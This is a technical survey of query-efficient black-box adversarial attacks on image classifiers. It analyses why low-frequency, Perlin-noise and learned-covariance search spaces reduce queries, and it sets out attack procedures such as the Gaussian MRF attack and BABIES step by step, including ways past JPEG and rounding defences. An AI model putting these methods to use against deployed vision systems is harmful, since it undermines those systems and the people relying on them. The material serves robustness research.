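In untargeted attacks, switching from pixels to waves cut the median by 38% and the mean by 23%, and the changes to the images were smaller. In targeted attacks, the median fell by 31% but the mean rose by 12%, because waves made the typical attack faster but made a few attacks much slower or made them fail.

SimBA-DCT's failures may explain its higher mean query count. Guo, Gardner and colleagues report that it failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, although the success rate in their results implies 3.5%. If the mean counts each failure as 60,000 queries, the higher failure rate adds 2,100 queries to it, and the successful attacks averaged only about 7,000. If the mean covers only successful attacks, then attacks that nearly failed must have raised it. In either case, low frequencies are a poor choice for some images on which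 the pixel version succeeded.

The two versions of SimBA use the same algorithm, so the choice of directions explains the difference in their results. But a cosine wave differs from a single pixel in more than frequency, since it also spreads the change over the whole image. RBC Borealis asked whether earlier low-frequency attacks gained from the low frequencies or just from a smaller search space, and SimBA's results don't show which either. On the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, cosine waves had no advantage over single pixels.

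### The search rule still matters

*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) ran NES in the same space of 2,352 low-frequency coefficients. On a ResNet-50 with an L2 limit of 3, NES succeeded on 91.8% of images, with an average of 2,748 queries per success. SimBA-DCT's published results for that network are 97.8% and 1,283 queries. The comparison somewhat favours SimBA-DCT, which has no fixed distance limit and whose average distance was slightly above 3. Still, two attacks on the same subspace can differ as much as the same attack does with and without the restriction to low frequencies.

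Changing one wave at a time seemed to help in a more controlled comparison from the same experiments. Roith and colleagues also tested consensus-based optimization, in which a group of trial images drifts towards an average weighted by their losses while random noise spreads them out. The attack succeeded on 33.7% of images when the noise changed all the coefficients at once, and on 77.0% when it changed a single coefficient. Both versions used the same subspace, but the second also stopped scaling the noise by each image's distance from the average.

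Roith and colleagues also tried to reproduce SimBA-DCT, using the original code. Their success rate was 86.9%, with an average of 2,112 queries per successful attack and an average L2 distance of 4.6, all worse than the published figures. They suggest that they may have attacked different images. A simpler explanation is that they attacked Inception v3, while the published figures are for ResNet-50. Guo, Gardner and colleagues had already found Inception v3 noticeably harder to attack, with some images taking more than 10,000 queries. The rerun is therefore weak evidence against the original result, but it shows how much the query count depends on the target network.

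### Low frequencies in later attacks

Many later attacks combine low-frequency sampling with other ideas. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2020) searches a low-frequency subspace with a different optimization method and reports up to 24% fewer queries than earlier attacks. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a survey and benchmark of black-box attacks, describes several label-only methods that use the DCT. The score-based attack in *GSBA$^K$* (2025) draws its noise from the lowest quarter of frequencies along each axis, which leaves 9,408 dimensions. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) also restricts the starting directions of a label-only attack to low frequencies, but isolates those frequencies with wavelets, which are short, localized waves.

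A strict cut-off may still exclude useful directions. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024), an attack that combined low-frequency bands with some of their higher-frequency components reached an average success rate of 99%, higher than attacks limited to a single band. This may also explain SimBA-DCT's targeted failures, since the pixel version, which does not restrict frequency, succeeded on those images.

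## Why low frequencies help, and when they do not

The case for searching low frequencies, as Guo, Frank and Weinberger present it, rests on three claims:

1. Natural images carry most of the information about their class in low frequencies.
2. Networks trained on such images therefore respond most strongly to low-frequency patterns.
3. Misleading directions are therefore more common among low-frequency patterns than in the whole space of images.

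An attacker needs only the last claim, which could be true even if the other two were false.

### Which frequencies classifiers use

The claim about class information comes from JPEG, which discards detail that people hardly notice but that a network may use. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, removed all frequencies above a cut-off from small images and found that the networks' accuracy kept improving as the cut-off was raised. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites earlier work with the same result for convolutional networks. Low frequencies may still carry most of the information, but classifiers also use higher frequencies.

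Whether networks respond most strongly to low frequencies depends partly on how they are built. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood of pixels and uses the same weights $w_k$ everywhere. Suppose its input is a single wave $e^{i\omega x}$ and the image wraps around at the edges. The output is then

$$\sum_k w_k e^{i\omega(x-k)} = \Big(\sum_k w_k e^{-i\omega k}\Big)\, e^{i\omega x},$$

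which is the same wave multiplied by a factor that depends only on its frequency. In a stack of layers, these factors multiply. If each of ten layers amplified one wave by 1.5 and left another unchanged, the first would come out 58 times as strong.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, use this property to prove that the most sensitive direction of a purely linear convolutional network is a single wave. Layers that shrink the image mix a few waves together. Because real networks are not linear, Tsuzuku and Sato also tested the idea by adding one wave to every image in a batch and counting how many predictions changed. They repeated this for each frequency.

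They then chose one wave and used it against four ImageNet networks. With an L-infinity limit of 10/255, it changed 35% to 50% of predictions, compared with 8% to 12% for random noise under the same limit. A wave is about 22% longer than uniform noise in L2 distance, which is far too little to explain a fourfold difference. (Changing a single pixel had almost no effect, but that change was also more than ten times shorter.)

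The ImageNet networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively insensitive to high ones. Networks without convolutions, trained on smaller image datasets, mostly had no sensitive frequencies. The sensitivity therefore seems to come at least partly from the convolutions, not only from the content of photographs.

On small images, high frequencies can be the better choice. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, attacked a standard CIFAR-10 network with exact gradients. When they limited the strength of each wave to 8/255, their high-frequency attack worked, but their low-frequency attack failed until they raised the limit to 50/255. However, if the low band contained fewer waves, the same limit allowed a smaller total change there, so the gap in L2 distance may be much less than sixfold.

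None of this rules out the third claim. At $r = 1/8$, restricting the search to low frequencies saves queries as long as they hold more than 1/64 of the squared gradient. This can be true even if most of the gradient lies in the middle frequencies. The saving depends on how much gradient there is per wave across the whole band, which the tests of single waves do not measure.

### Is it frequency or just a smaller space?

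Low-frequency attacks search far fewer dimensions, and that alone might explain why they need fewer queries. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* with masks that set most of a perturbation's DCT coefficients to zero. The four masks kept equal numbers of coefficients, taken from the lowest frequencies, the highest frequencies, a middle band or a random selection. In the setting they examined most closely, each mask kept 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 coefficients in each colour channel, or 18.3%.

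The attacker had exact gradients and took one or ten steps, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255 for untargeted attacks and 32/255 for targeted ones. The targets were 1,000 ImageNet images on three kinds of classifier:

- NasNet, a network with no defence.
- A network that had undergone adversarial training, which means that its developers trained it on adversarial images.
- The same adversarially trained network behind each of the top four defences from a 2017 competition at the NeurIPS conference. These defences remove noise from the image, resize and pad it at random, shift and rotate it, or smooth it.

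The low-frequency mask always beat the other three. Since the masks were the same size, the size of the space cannot explain this. But low-frequency attacks did not always beat attacks with no mask:

| Source of gradients and target | Low-frequency attack compared with no mask |
|---|---|
| NasNet's own gradients, against NasNet | Worse |
| Adversarially trained network's own gradients, against that network | Better after one untargeted step and in targeted attacks, but not after ten untargeted steps |
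| Adversarially trained network's gradients, against the same network behind a defence | Much better |
| Other networks' gradients, against defended networks | Much better in untargeted attacks, but no success in targeted ones |
| Undefended networks' gradients, against NasNet | No better |

The competition's winning defence, a trained noise remover, gave the network no extra protection against low-frequency changes. Sharma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training had removed weaknesses mainly outside the low frequencies. They leave open whether low-frequency changes are inherently hard to defend against or whether adversarial training produces too few low-frequency examples.

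The names of the masks can be misleading. By the construction Sharma and colleagues describe, the low mask of this size includes waves with periods as short as 4.7 pixels. Waves in the middle mask have periods between 2.6 and 3.1 pixels in their faster-varying direction, which is already very fine detail. A network most sensitive to waves of, say, 10 pixels would therefore be more vulnerable to attacks that use the low mask. So the result does not contradict Tsuzuku and Sato's finding that ImageNet networks are most sensitive to middle frequencies.

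### Exact gradients and random samples

Restricting perturbations to low frequencies weakened attacks that used exact gradients on an undefended NasNet, but it saved many queries when the attacker sampled directions at random on an undefended ResNet-50. Random sampling mostly finds directions unrelated to the gradient, and the restriction removes many of them. With exact gradients, the attacker already knows the best direction, so the restriction can only remove part of it.

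Suppose the lowest 1/64 of the waves hold 40% of the squared gradient, the rough figure implied by the exact-gradient attacks on ImageNet. For short steps of a fixed L2 length, restricting an attack to these waves cuts the progress of an attacker with exact gradients to $\sqrt{0.4}$, or 63%, of what it was. For an attacker who samples a few random directions, the restriction raises the squared cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient by a factor of 0.4 × 64, or about 26, so progress per step grows about fivefold.

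The mask experiment identifies the frequencies that contain useful changes, but it does not measure how many queries each mask would save. Sharma and colleagues' attacker never sampled, so a smaller space could not help it in the way it helps a query attacker. Running the NES attack with all four masks would measure the savings. The nearest existing test is the label-only attack that did much better with low-frequency waves than with about as many random directions.

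Low frequencies helped against adversarially trained networks even when the attacker had exact gradients, so this benefit needs another explanation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that low-frequency changes are easier to find in a few steps. One exact gradient describes the loss only near the starting image, so it can be a poor guide to a single step of 16/255. After ten untargeted steps, the unrestricted attacker could succeed consistently, and the low-frequency advantage disappeared.

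### Perlin noise, tiles and trained decoders

Smooth patterns do not have to be cosine waves. Sharma and colleagues repeated their tests with perturbations they had smoothed, either by blurring them or by shrinking and then enlarging them. Both methods gave the same trends as the low-frequency mask.

In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) used Perlin noise, which computer graphics artists use to make natural-looking textures such as clouds. In their simplest test, the attacker added random changes of a fixed L2 length to the image and reduced the length whenever one fooled the classifier. The attacker had 1,000 queries for each 64 × 64 image. Against the five strongest defended models in a 2018 competition, the median distance fell from 11.15 with Gaussian noise to 4.28 with Perlin noise, which the paper reports as a 63% reduction (the rounded medians give 62%).

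They also put Perlin noise into the Boundary Attack and ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 with no special defence. An attack succeeded if it got within an L2 distance of 25.89 of the original image in 15,000 queries. Perlin noise raised the success rate from 33% to 57%. This comparison isolates the effect of the noise better than the one with the low-frequency Boundary Attack of Guo, Frank and Weinberger, which also halved the number of queries per step.

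The gain was smaller in targeted attacks on the competition's defended models, where Perlin noise reduced the median distance after 1,000 queries by 25%, from 20.2 to 15.1. A second change to the Boundary Attack concentrated the noise where the current image still differed from the original. This change alone had a 44% success rate on Inception v3, and adding Perlin noise raised it to 80%. An attacker can therefore favor certain frequencies and certain parts of the image at the same time.

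Brunner and colleagues describe the tiled patterns of Ilyas and colleagues as essentially another low-frequency bias. Those tiles also reduced the number of queries, even though their sharp edges contain some high frequencies. Evidently, patterns that mostly vary slowly are enough, and a strict frequency cut-off is not necessary.

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, tried to learn a better space from data. Their attacker searches over a small table of numbers and uses a decoder to turn it into a full-sized change. One decoder simply enlarges the table by smooth interpolation. The other comes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. The attacker trains it beforehand on unlabelled images, which takes no queries. In targeted attacks, the average number of queries before the first success was:

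| | Smooth enlargement | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 612 | 510 |
| CIFAR-10 | 624 | 259 |
| ImageNet | 14,229 | 13,525 |

On ImageNet, training the decoder reduced queries by only 5%, and by 1% when Tu and colleagues counted queries until both versions reached the same distance. Learning what natural images look like therefore added little beyond smoothness, though the sample was only 50 images. On CIFAR-10, the trained decoder did much better, which suggests that smoothness is a poor guide to useful directions on small images.

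### Small images

Restricting the search to low frequencies saves few or no queries on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10. Guo, Gardner and colleagues ran targeted SimBA attacks on 1,000 of these images. The pixel version needed 322 queries on average and SimBA-DCT needed 353. Both always succeeded, but SimBA-DCT made slightly larger changes, with an average L2 distance of 2.21 compared with 2.04.

One reason is that a small image has few low-frequency waves. Guo, Gardner and colleagues did not adjust their settings for CIFAR-10. At $r = 1/8$, the list starts with 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 waves, and the attacker uses these up in about 70 queries. The median attack took 312 queries, enough to try about 215 waves, so most of the waves it tried were added after the first 48 ran out.

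Sharma and colleagues found a similar result with exact gradients. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, their attack succeeded on 54.6% of images with all 32 × 32 frequencies, 46.4% with the lowest 16 × 16 and 26.5% with the lowest 4 × 4. These rates include the 12.9% of images that the network already misclassified. An attacker with exact gradients should not expect the restriction to help, and here it did not help even against adversarial training. Sharma and colleagues think that such small images lack the wide range of frequencies found in larger photographs.

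In Tu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, a smaller search space helped only when the attacker had learned it from images, and a merely smooth one seems to have made the attack slower. They report that searching through the trained decoder took about 35% to 40% fewer queries than searching all the pixels on CIFAR-10, and at least 95% fewer on ImageNet. The decoder search took 259 queries on CIFAR-10, so the full search would have taken about 400 to 430, while smooth enlargement took 624.

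Some larger images also resist low-frequency attacks, including the few percent of ImageNet images on which SimBA-DCT's targeted attacks failed. Guo, Gardner and colleagues suggest choosing the range of frequencies separately for each image, as Hyperband does for the low-frequency Boundary Attack. Perlin noise might also help, since it favours low frequencies without strictly excluding the others, but Brunner and colleagues did not test whether it works on these images.

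### JPEG compression and rounding

The low-frequency Boundary Attack got past JPEG compression and rounding largely because these defences discard little of a low-frequency perturbation. JPEG divides an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, takes the DCT of each block, and rounds the coefficients, usually more coarsely at high frequencies. Guo, Frank and Weinberger used JPEG at quality 75. With the standard brightness table, this setting rounds a block's average brightness coefficient to a multiple of 8 and its highest-frequency coefficient to a multiple of 50, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255. If that highest-frequency coefficient is near zero, a fine pattern that adds less than 25 to it disappears. A wave with a period of 17 pixels completes less than half a cycle within one block, so most of it goes into the block's lowest-frequency coefficients, which JPEG preserves well.

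Rounding each colour value to 3 bits leaves eight levels, about 0.14 apart. If a smooth pattern brightens a region by 0.02, about one pixel value in seven moves up to the next level. The region still becomes about 0.02 brighter on average, so the network receives a rough version of the pattern. When neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, the few that cross a level form a sparse and mostly different pattern.

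This explains why low-frequency changes survive, but it may not fully explain why the original Boundary Attack made no progress. That attack shrinks its sideways moves when they fail, and rounding can erase a very small move. The low-frequency version uses large sideways moves of a fixed size. Guo, Gardner and colleagues likewise link the failure to transformations that "quantize the decision boundary". Running the original attack with large, fixed moves would show how much of the difference comes from frequency. Cheng and colleagues' score-based attack succeeded more often with enlarged random patterns, which is better evidence for the effect of frequency because only the directions changed.

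### Vision transformers and adversarial training

Most measurements of query savings come from convolutional networks. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, so the argument about single waves passing through convolutions does not apply to them in the same way.

Chen, Yang and colleagues compared convolutional networks and transformers in 2025. They made adversarial images with exact gradients, removed the higher frequencies, and measured how accurately the networks classified what remained. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks classified the low-frequency parts of adversarial and original images with almost the same accuracy. As the researchers restored higher frequencies, accuracy on the adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. For three transformers, accuracy on adversarial and original images already differed by 10 to 20 percentage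 points at low frequencies. The harmful changes were mainly in middle and high frequencies for convolutional networks, and in low and middle frequencies for transformers.

Low-frequency search might therefore save more queries on transformers. But the test measured only where an unrestricted attacker placed the harmful changes, so it does not show how well an attacker restricted to low frequencies would do. Chen, Yang and colleagues also did not count queries, and their images were at most 64 pixels wide.

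Results on larger models are more complicated. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares the frequencies in gradient-based attacks on three ImageNet models. A normally trained transformer, ViT-B/16, relied on middle frequencies more than an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 or a classifier built on a diffusion model's internal features. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. With exact gradients and a perturbation limit of 8/255, low-frequency, high-frequency and unrestricted attacks all had high success rates, so both low and high frequencies contain changes that mislead these models.

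*Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measures which frequencies a model detects best, then adds noise of equal strength at different frequencies. Accuracy dropped most when the noise was at the frequencies the model detected best. This suggests that an attacker could in principle use a few queries to find these frequencies and then search there, instead of assuming that the lowest ones are best.

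The evidence on adversarial training is more consistent. In tests by Chen, Yang and colleagues, adversarially trained ResNets already showed a gap at low and middle frequencies, while normally trained ones did not. Faghri and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training made networks more robust to high-frequency changes but less robust to low-frequency ones. These findings and the mask experiment make adversarially trained ImageNet networks a promising target for low-frequency search, but the CIFAR-10 results show that the advantage may not carry over to small images.

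Changing which frequencies a network relies on does not by itself make it robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) compares networks biased towards low frequencies with networks trained with guidance from brain data. Frequency reliance shifted much more in the low-frequency networks than in the brain-guided ones, but biasing networks by filtering images did not improve their robustness.

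### Visible patterns

Low-frequency changes can be easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found that changes limited to 128 × 128 or fewer frequencies per channel were visible at an L-infinity limit of 16/255, although people could still recognize what the image showed. Changes with no frequency restriction remained imperceptible even at 32/255. An L-infinity limit caps only the largest change to any pixel, so it allows a smooth patch of colour as readily as fine grain of the same strength, but people notice the patch more easily.

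For the same reason, *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) changes only middle and high frequencies in its attacks. Guo, Frank and Weinberger, by contrast, describe their low-frequency changes as imperceptible, but the changes in their exact-gradient test had L2 lengths of only about 3 to 5. A change that uses the full 16/255 at every pixel of a 299 × 299 colour image has a length of about 32. Low-frequency attacks can therefore produce inconspicuous images if the total change is small enough, but when they reduce the query count under the same L-infinity limit, the change may be more noticeable.

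## Combining curvature with frequency

Hessian-aware and low-frequency attackers both choose the covariance $C$ of the search distribution, which sets how much of the search goes into each direction. For small shifts, the resulting gradient estimate averages to $Cg$ instead of the gradient $g$. Ye and colleagues learn $C$ from queries and aim for the inverse of the Hessian. Guo, Frank and Weinberger fix it before the first query. If the columns of a matrix $\Phi$ are the cosine waves, each of length 1, their covariance is

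$$C = \Phi\,\mathrm{diag}(1, \dots, 1, 0, \dots, 0)\,\Phi^\top ,$$

with a 1 for every wave they keep and a 0 for every wave they drop.

A low-frequency search is a preconditioned search with a fixed diagonal preconditioner, where the coordinates are waves instead of pixels. It is equivalent to assuming a Hessian with curvature 1 along low-frequency waves and infinite curvature along high-frequency ones. The NES attack uses neither curvature nor frequency. As Roith and colleagues explain, natural evolution strategies can adjust any parameter of the search distribution, but the attack version fixes the covariance at a multiple of the identity and moves only the mean.

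### Why waves are the natural coordinates

Suppose the covariance between two pixels depends only on their offset. For pixels $i$ and $j$ in a row that wraps around at its edges, it can be written as $c(i - j)$. Multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave is then a convolution, which gives the same wave times a constant, just as for a convolutional layer. Every wave is therefore an eigenvector, and the constant, $\sum_k c(k)\cos(\omega k)$, is the variance along it. An attacker needs one variance per wave, or 150,528 numbers for a 224 × 224 colour image, instead of a matrix with 22.7 billion entries. They can also let the variance fall gradually with frequency, whereas the DCT attacks cut it off at a fixed frequency.

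Wrapping around wrongly treats the top and bottom rows of the image as neighbours. The DCT avoids this by treating the image as mirrored at its edges. Such a covariance also cannot favour one part of the image. This is a bigger limitation, because Brunner and colleagues gained a lot by concentrating noise where two images differed. The diagonal version of ZO-HessAware can favour particular pixels but not particular frequencies.

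### Large gradients and low curvature are different things

A prior over frequencies usually describes the frequencies at which gradients tend to be large. Let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top]$ be the covariance of gradients $g$ across images, assuming their mean is zero. The average squared slope along a unit direction $v$ is $v^\top \Sigma v$. An attacker who can test $q$ perpendicular directions will capture the most squared gradient norm, on average, by choosing the $q$ eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ with the largest eigenvalues. Low-frequency attackers assume that these eigenvectors vary slowly across the image.

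The inverse Hessian can rank directions in the opposite order from the gradient covariance. In the earlier valley $(100x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$, if the two coordinates of the starting point are independent with variance 1, the gradient $(100x_1, x_2)$ has variances 10,000 and 1. The inverse Hessian has diagonal entries 0.01 and 1. Sampling with the gradient covariance therefore favours tests along $x_1$, because the slope there is usually large, while scaling by the inverse Hessian shortens moves along $x_1$, because the slope there changes quickly.

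These recommendations are compatible because the first concerns where to measure and the second concerns how far to move. But using one matrix in place of the other reverses which directions the attacker searches most. The diagonal version of ZO-HessAware uses squared gradients as its Hessian, so it searches least along the pixels with the largest measured slopes, where an attacker with a gradient prior would search most.

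### The Gaussian Markov random field attack

In *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020) estimate a gradient covariance for each classifier instead of assuming one. They find that gradients at nearby pixels are clearly correlated on both MNIST and ImageNet, and they model the gradient as a Gaussian Markov random field, in which each value depends directly only on its neighbours. This makes the inverse covariance $\Lambda = \Sigma^{-1}$ simple. Every pixel has the same diagonal entry $\alpha$, every pair of adjacent pixels has the entry $\beta$, and one to three more numbers cover diagonal neighbours, more distant pixels and colour channels.

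The attack has an offline part and an online part:

1. Take a few images that are not under attack (ten for ImageNet), query each one with ten random shifts, and turn the answers into rough gradient estimates.
2. Choose the parameters that make these estimates most likely, by minimizing $\mathrm{tr}(S\Lambda) - \log\det\Lambda$, where $S$ is the covariance of the estimates.
3. For each image under attack, measure how the loss changes along $m$ slow waves.
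4. Combine the measurements with the prior into a gradient estimate $\hat g$.
5. Move every pixel by the full L-infinity limit, in the direction of the sign of $\hat g$.

The Fourier basis makes step 2 affordable. With entries $\gamma$ for diagonal neighbours, as in the MNIST model, the eigenvalue of $\Lambda$ for a wave with frequencies $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ is

$$\lambda(\omega_1, \omega_2) = \alpha + 2\beta(\cos\omega_1 + \cos\omega_2) + 4\gamma\cos\omega_1\cos\omega_2 ,$$

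and the determinant is the product of these values. The published MNIST parameters are $\alpha$ = 21.09 million, $\beta$ = −5.12 million and $\gamma$ = 0.28 million. They give 1.77 million for a constant pattern and 42.7 million for a checkerboard, so the model expects gradients to have 24 times as much variance along the slowest pattern as along the fastest.

The fitting step seems unlikely to produce such a strong preference. Each rough estimate is a random direction multiplied by the slope along it. If the loss is roughly linear, the identity from Berahas and colleagues implies that the average variance of these estimates along any wave lies between one and three times the average squared gradient length, so a fit to many of them should be almost even across frequencies. Sahu and colleagues used only 25 estimates on MNIST, so chance plays some part, but probably not enough to explain a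 factor of 24.

In the ImageNet parameters for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the entry linking the same pixel in adjacent colour channels is larger in magnitude than the entry linking neighbouring pixels (−232 against −24 for VGG-16), so gradients tend to agree across colours. DCT attacks do not use this agreement, because the low-frequency noise of Guo, Frank and Weinberger is independent in each channel. For Inception v3, the link between neighbouring pixels is stronger than the link between colour channels.

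### What the prior does once the attacker tests waves

The estimate in step 4 is the mean of the gradient's distribution given the measurements,

$$\hat g = \Big(\Lambda + \frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{X^\top \ell}{\sigma^2},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the shifts, $\ell$ lists the changes in loss, and $\sigma$ is the assumed measurement error. With random shifts, the prior would spread information to neighbouring pixels. With waves, the formula becomes much simpler. If each shift has length $\delta$ and lies along a wave with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, the estimated slope along that wave is

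$$\frac{\ell_j}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + \sigma^2\lambda_j},$$

and the estimate along every untested wave is zero. The covariance then has only two uses. It selects the waves to test, and it shrinks the measured slopes, more strongly for faster waves. Since the attacker takes only the sign of the final estimate, shrinking all slopes equally would change nothing.

Sahu and colleagues compared their attack with four others on 1,000 ImageNet images. All attacks were untargeted, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image. Bandits is the attack from *Prior Convictions*, and Parsimonious treats the attack as a combinatorial search. The query counts are means over successful attacks.

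| | VGG-16: success | Queries | ResNet-50: success | Queries | Inception v3: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 72.5% | 453 | 55.7% | 464 | 45.0% | 448 |
| NES with Fourier waves | 84.4% | 395 | 70.5% | 406 | 53.6% | 418 |
| Bandits | 85.8% | 141 | 77.5% | 190 | 68.4% | 204 |
| Parsimonious | 99.1% | 165 | 97.3% | 179 | 79.9% | 254 |
| Markov random field | 95.2% | 57 | 92.0% | 84 | 75.0% | 170 |

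Fitting the parameters added only 0.2 queries per image. Parsimonious succeeded more often, but if each failure counts as 1,000 queries, the Markov random field attack has the lower mean on all three networks: 102 queries against 173 on VGG-16, 157 against 201 on ResNet-50, and 377 against 404 on Inception v3. The Markov random field attack does better at small budgets, but Parsimonious overtakes it at about 450 queries.

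Switching NES to Fourier waves raised its success rate by 9 to 15 percentage points. The Markov random field attack's success rate was another 11 to 21 points higher, but the covariance can't account for the whole gap, because NES takes many small steps while the newer attack takes a single full-sized one. A test on MNIST comes closer to isolating the covariance's effect. It compared the attack with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one sign step using the exact gradient. The attack overtook FGSM at about 75 queries with the fitted covariance, but never matched it when the identity matrix was used instead. Sahu and colleagues don't specify whether the identity version tested the same low-frequency waves, so the gain could come from the choice of waves, the shrinking, or both.

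An attacker who only recovered the gradient could not beat FGSM. On MNIST, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient fell from around 0.3 with 40 queries to around 0.2 with 200, even as the attack improved. Sahu and colleagues attribute the advantage over FGSM to information from other images, but the attack learns only three or four numbers from those. A likelier reason is that the exact gradient describes the loss only close to the image, while the attacker moves every pixel by the full limit. Slopes measured over a finite distance along low-frequency waves may better predict the effect of that move. On ImageNet, FGSM still did better against VGG-16, at 92.7% compared with 87.9% for the attack with 200 queries.

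A fitted prior also addresses a weakness of any fixed frequency range. Tsuzuku and Sato found that the frequencies in FGSM's changes differ between datasets and architectures. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* adapts the prior to the image instead of the classifier. Its label-only attack derives the distribution of its starting direction from the clean image's frequency content, which takes no queries.

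### Learning variances inside a low-frequency space

An attacker can also restrict the search to low-frequency coefficients and learn a variance for each one during the attack. *AdvSplat* (2026) does this in the style of CMA-ES, an optimizer that learns the covariance of its trial points, though it attacks models that reconstruct 3D scenes from photographs rather than image classifiers. It divides each image into blocks, keeps the low-frequency DCT coefficients of each block, and starts every coefficient with a variance of 1. It then updates the variances using the better half of each group of trials.

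Learning is slow even in the smaller space. The two rates at which new trials change the variances are roughly

$$\frac{2}{D^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2(\mu_{\text{eff}} - 2)}{D^2},$$

where $D$ is the total number of coefficients and $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of selected trials. With 2,352 coefficients, as in SimBA-DCT's first list, and $\mu_{\text{eff}} = 10$, each round replaces about 0.0003% of the old variances. After 1,000 rounds they would still be almost entirely the starting values. The mean and the overall step size adapt much faster, so such an attack may work well without having learned much about individual waves. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026) notes that CMA-ES is already common in score-based attacks and builds a label-only attack on it.

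### Why the loss bends more gently along a wave

Measuring curvature along one cosine wave at a time avoids the need to learn a covariance. *Exploiting the local parabolic landscapes of adversarial losses* (Tran, Lu and Zhang, 2022) introduces BABIES, an attack based on the observation that the loss looks like a parabola along a low-frequency cosine wave but has sharp corners along a single pixel.

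They explain this with a small network that reads a one-dimensional signal. A convolution with weights $(w_1, w_2, w_3)$ computes two neighbouring outputs,

$$y_2 = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3, \qquad y_3 = w_1x_2 + w_2x_3 + w_3x_4 .$$

A ReLU replaces negative outputs with zero, and max pooling passes on only the larger of the two results, $u = \max(y_2, y_3, 0)$.

If the attacker changes only $x_2$, the slope of $u$ is $w_2$ while $y_2$ is largest, $w_1$ while $y_3$ is largest, and zero when both are negative. With the sharpening filter $(-1, 5, -1)$, the slope can jump from 5 to −1 when $y_3$ becomes larger than $y_2$.

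Along a cosine wave $q$ of length 1, the two possible slopes are

$$w_1q_1 + w_2q_2 + w_3q_3 \quad\text{and}\quad w_1q_2 + w_2q_3 + w_3q_4 .$$

A slow wave hardly changes from one pixel to the next, so these two numbers are almost equal. For wave number $n$ in a signal of $N$ pixels, the jump between them is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{N}}\,\sin\!\Big(\frac{n\pi}{2N}\Big)\,\big(|w_1| + |w_2| + |w_3|\big).$$

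With $N = 224$, $n = 10$ and the same filter, this is 0.09, compared with 6 for the pixel.

The bound leaves out the jump to zero when the ReLU switches off. In this example that jump can reach 0.29, three times the bound, and making the wave slower does not remove it. It is still small compared with 6 because a wave of length 1 changes each pixel by at most $\sqrt{2/N}$, which keeps each corner in the loss small. The corners of many neighbourhoods also occur at different points along the way and blur into a smooth curve. Any change spread over the whole image has this advantage, including a fast wave or Gaussian noise. The argument therefore supports choosing waves over pixels more clearly than choosing slow waves over fast ones.

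Tran and colleagues examined the shape of the loss on four classifiers, two for ImageNet and two for CIFAR-10. One of each pair was L2-robust, meaning it had been adversarially trained on L2-limited changes. Around each of 50 images, they sampled the loss along 100 short segments in random wave directions and 100 in random pixel directions, then fitted a parabola to each segment. The fitted and true losses agreed closely along waves and much less well along pixels, and the agreement was best for the robust classifiers. Because a parabola can also fit a straight line perfectly, a close fit shows that the loss is smooth but not that it has useful curvature. The test also didn't include directions other than waves that spread across many pixels.

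### How BABIES works

BABIES starts from the same low-frequency list as SimBA-DCT on ImageNet but uses failed trials as well as successful ones. The loss is the probability of the original class, or minus the probability of the target class. In each round the attacker does the following:

1. Pick a random cosine wave $q$ from the list.
2. Query the image shifted by $+\varepsilon$ and by $-\varepsilon$ along $q$.
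3. If either shift lowers the loss, move to the better one.
4. If neither does, fit a parabola through the three known losses and move to its lowest point, without another query.

To find that point, let $L_-$, $L_0$ and $L_+$ be the losses at $-\varepsilon$, 0 and $+\varepsilon$. The parabola through them is $L_0 + bs + cs^2$, with

$$b = \frac{L_+ - L_-}{2\varepsilon}, \qquad c = \frac{L_+ - 2L_0 + L_-}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

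Its slope $b + 2cs$ is zero at $s^* = -b/(2c)$, which gives

$$s^* = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\cdot\frac{L_- - L_+}{L_+ - 2L_0 + L_-}, \qquad L(s^*) = L_0 - \frac{(L_+ - L_-)^2}{8\,(L_+ - 2L_0 + L_-)} .$$

Suppose the losses at −2, 0 and 2 are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.70. Neither shift lowered the loss, but the negative shift raised it less. The denominator is 0.12, so the parabola has its minimum at −0.08/0.12 = −0.67, where its value is 0.593.

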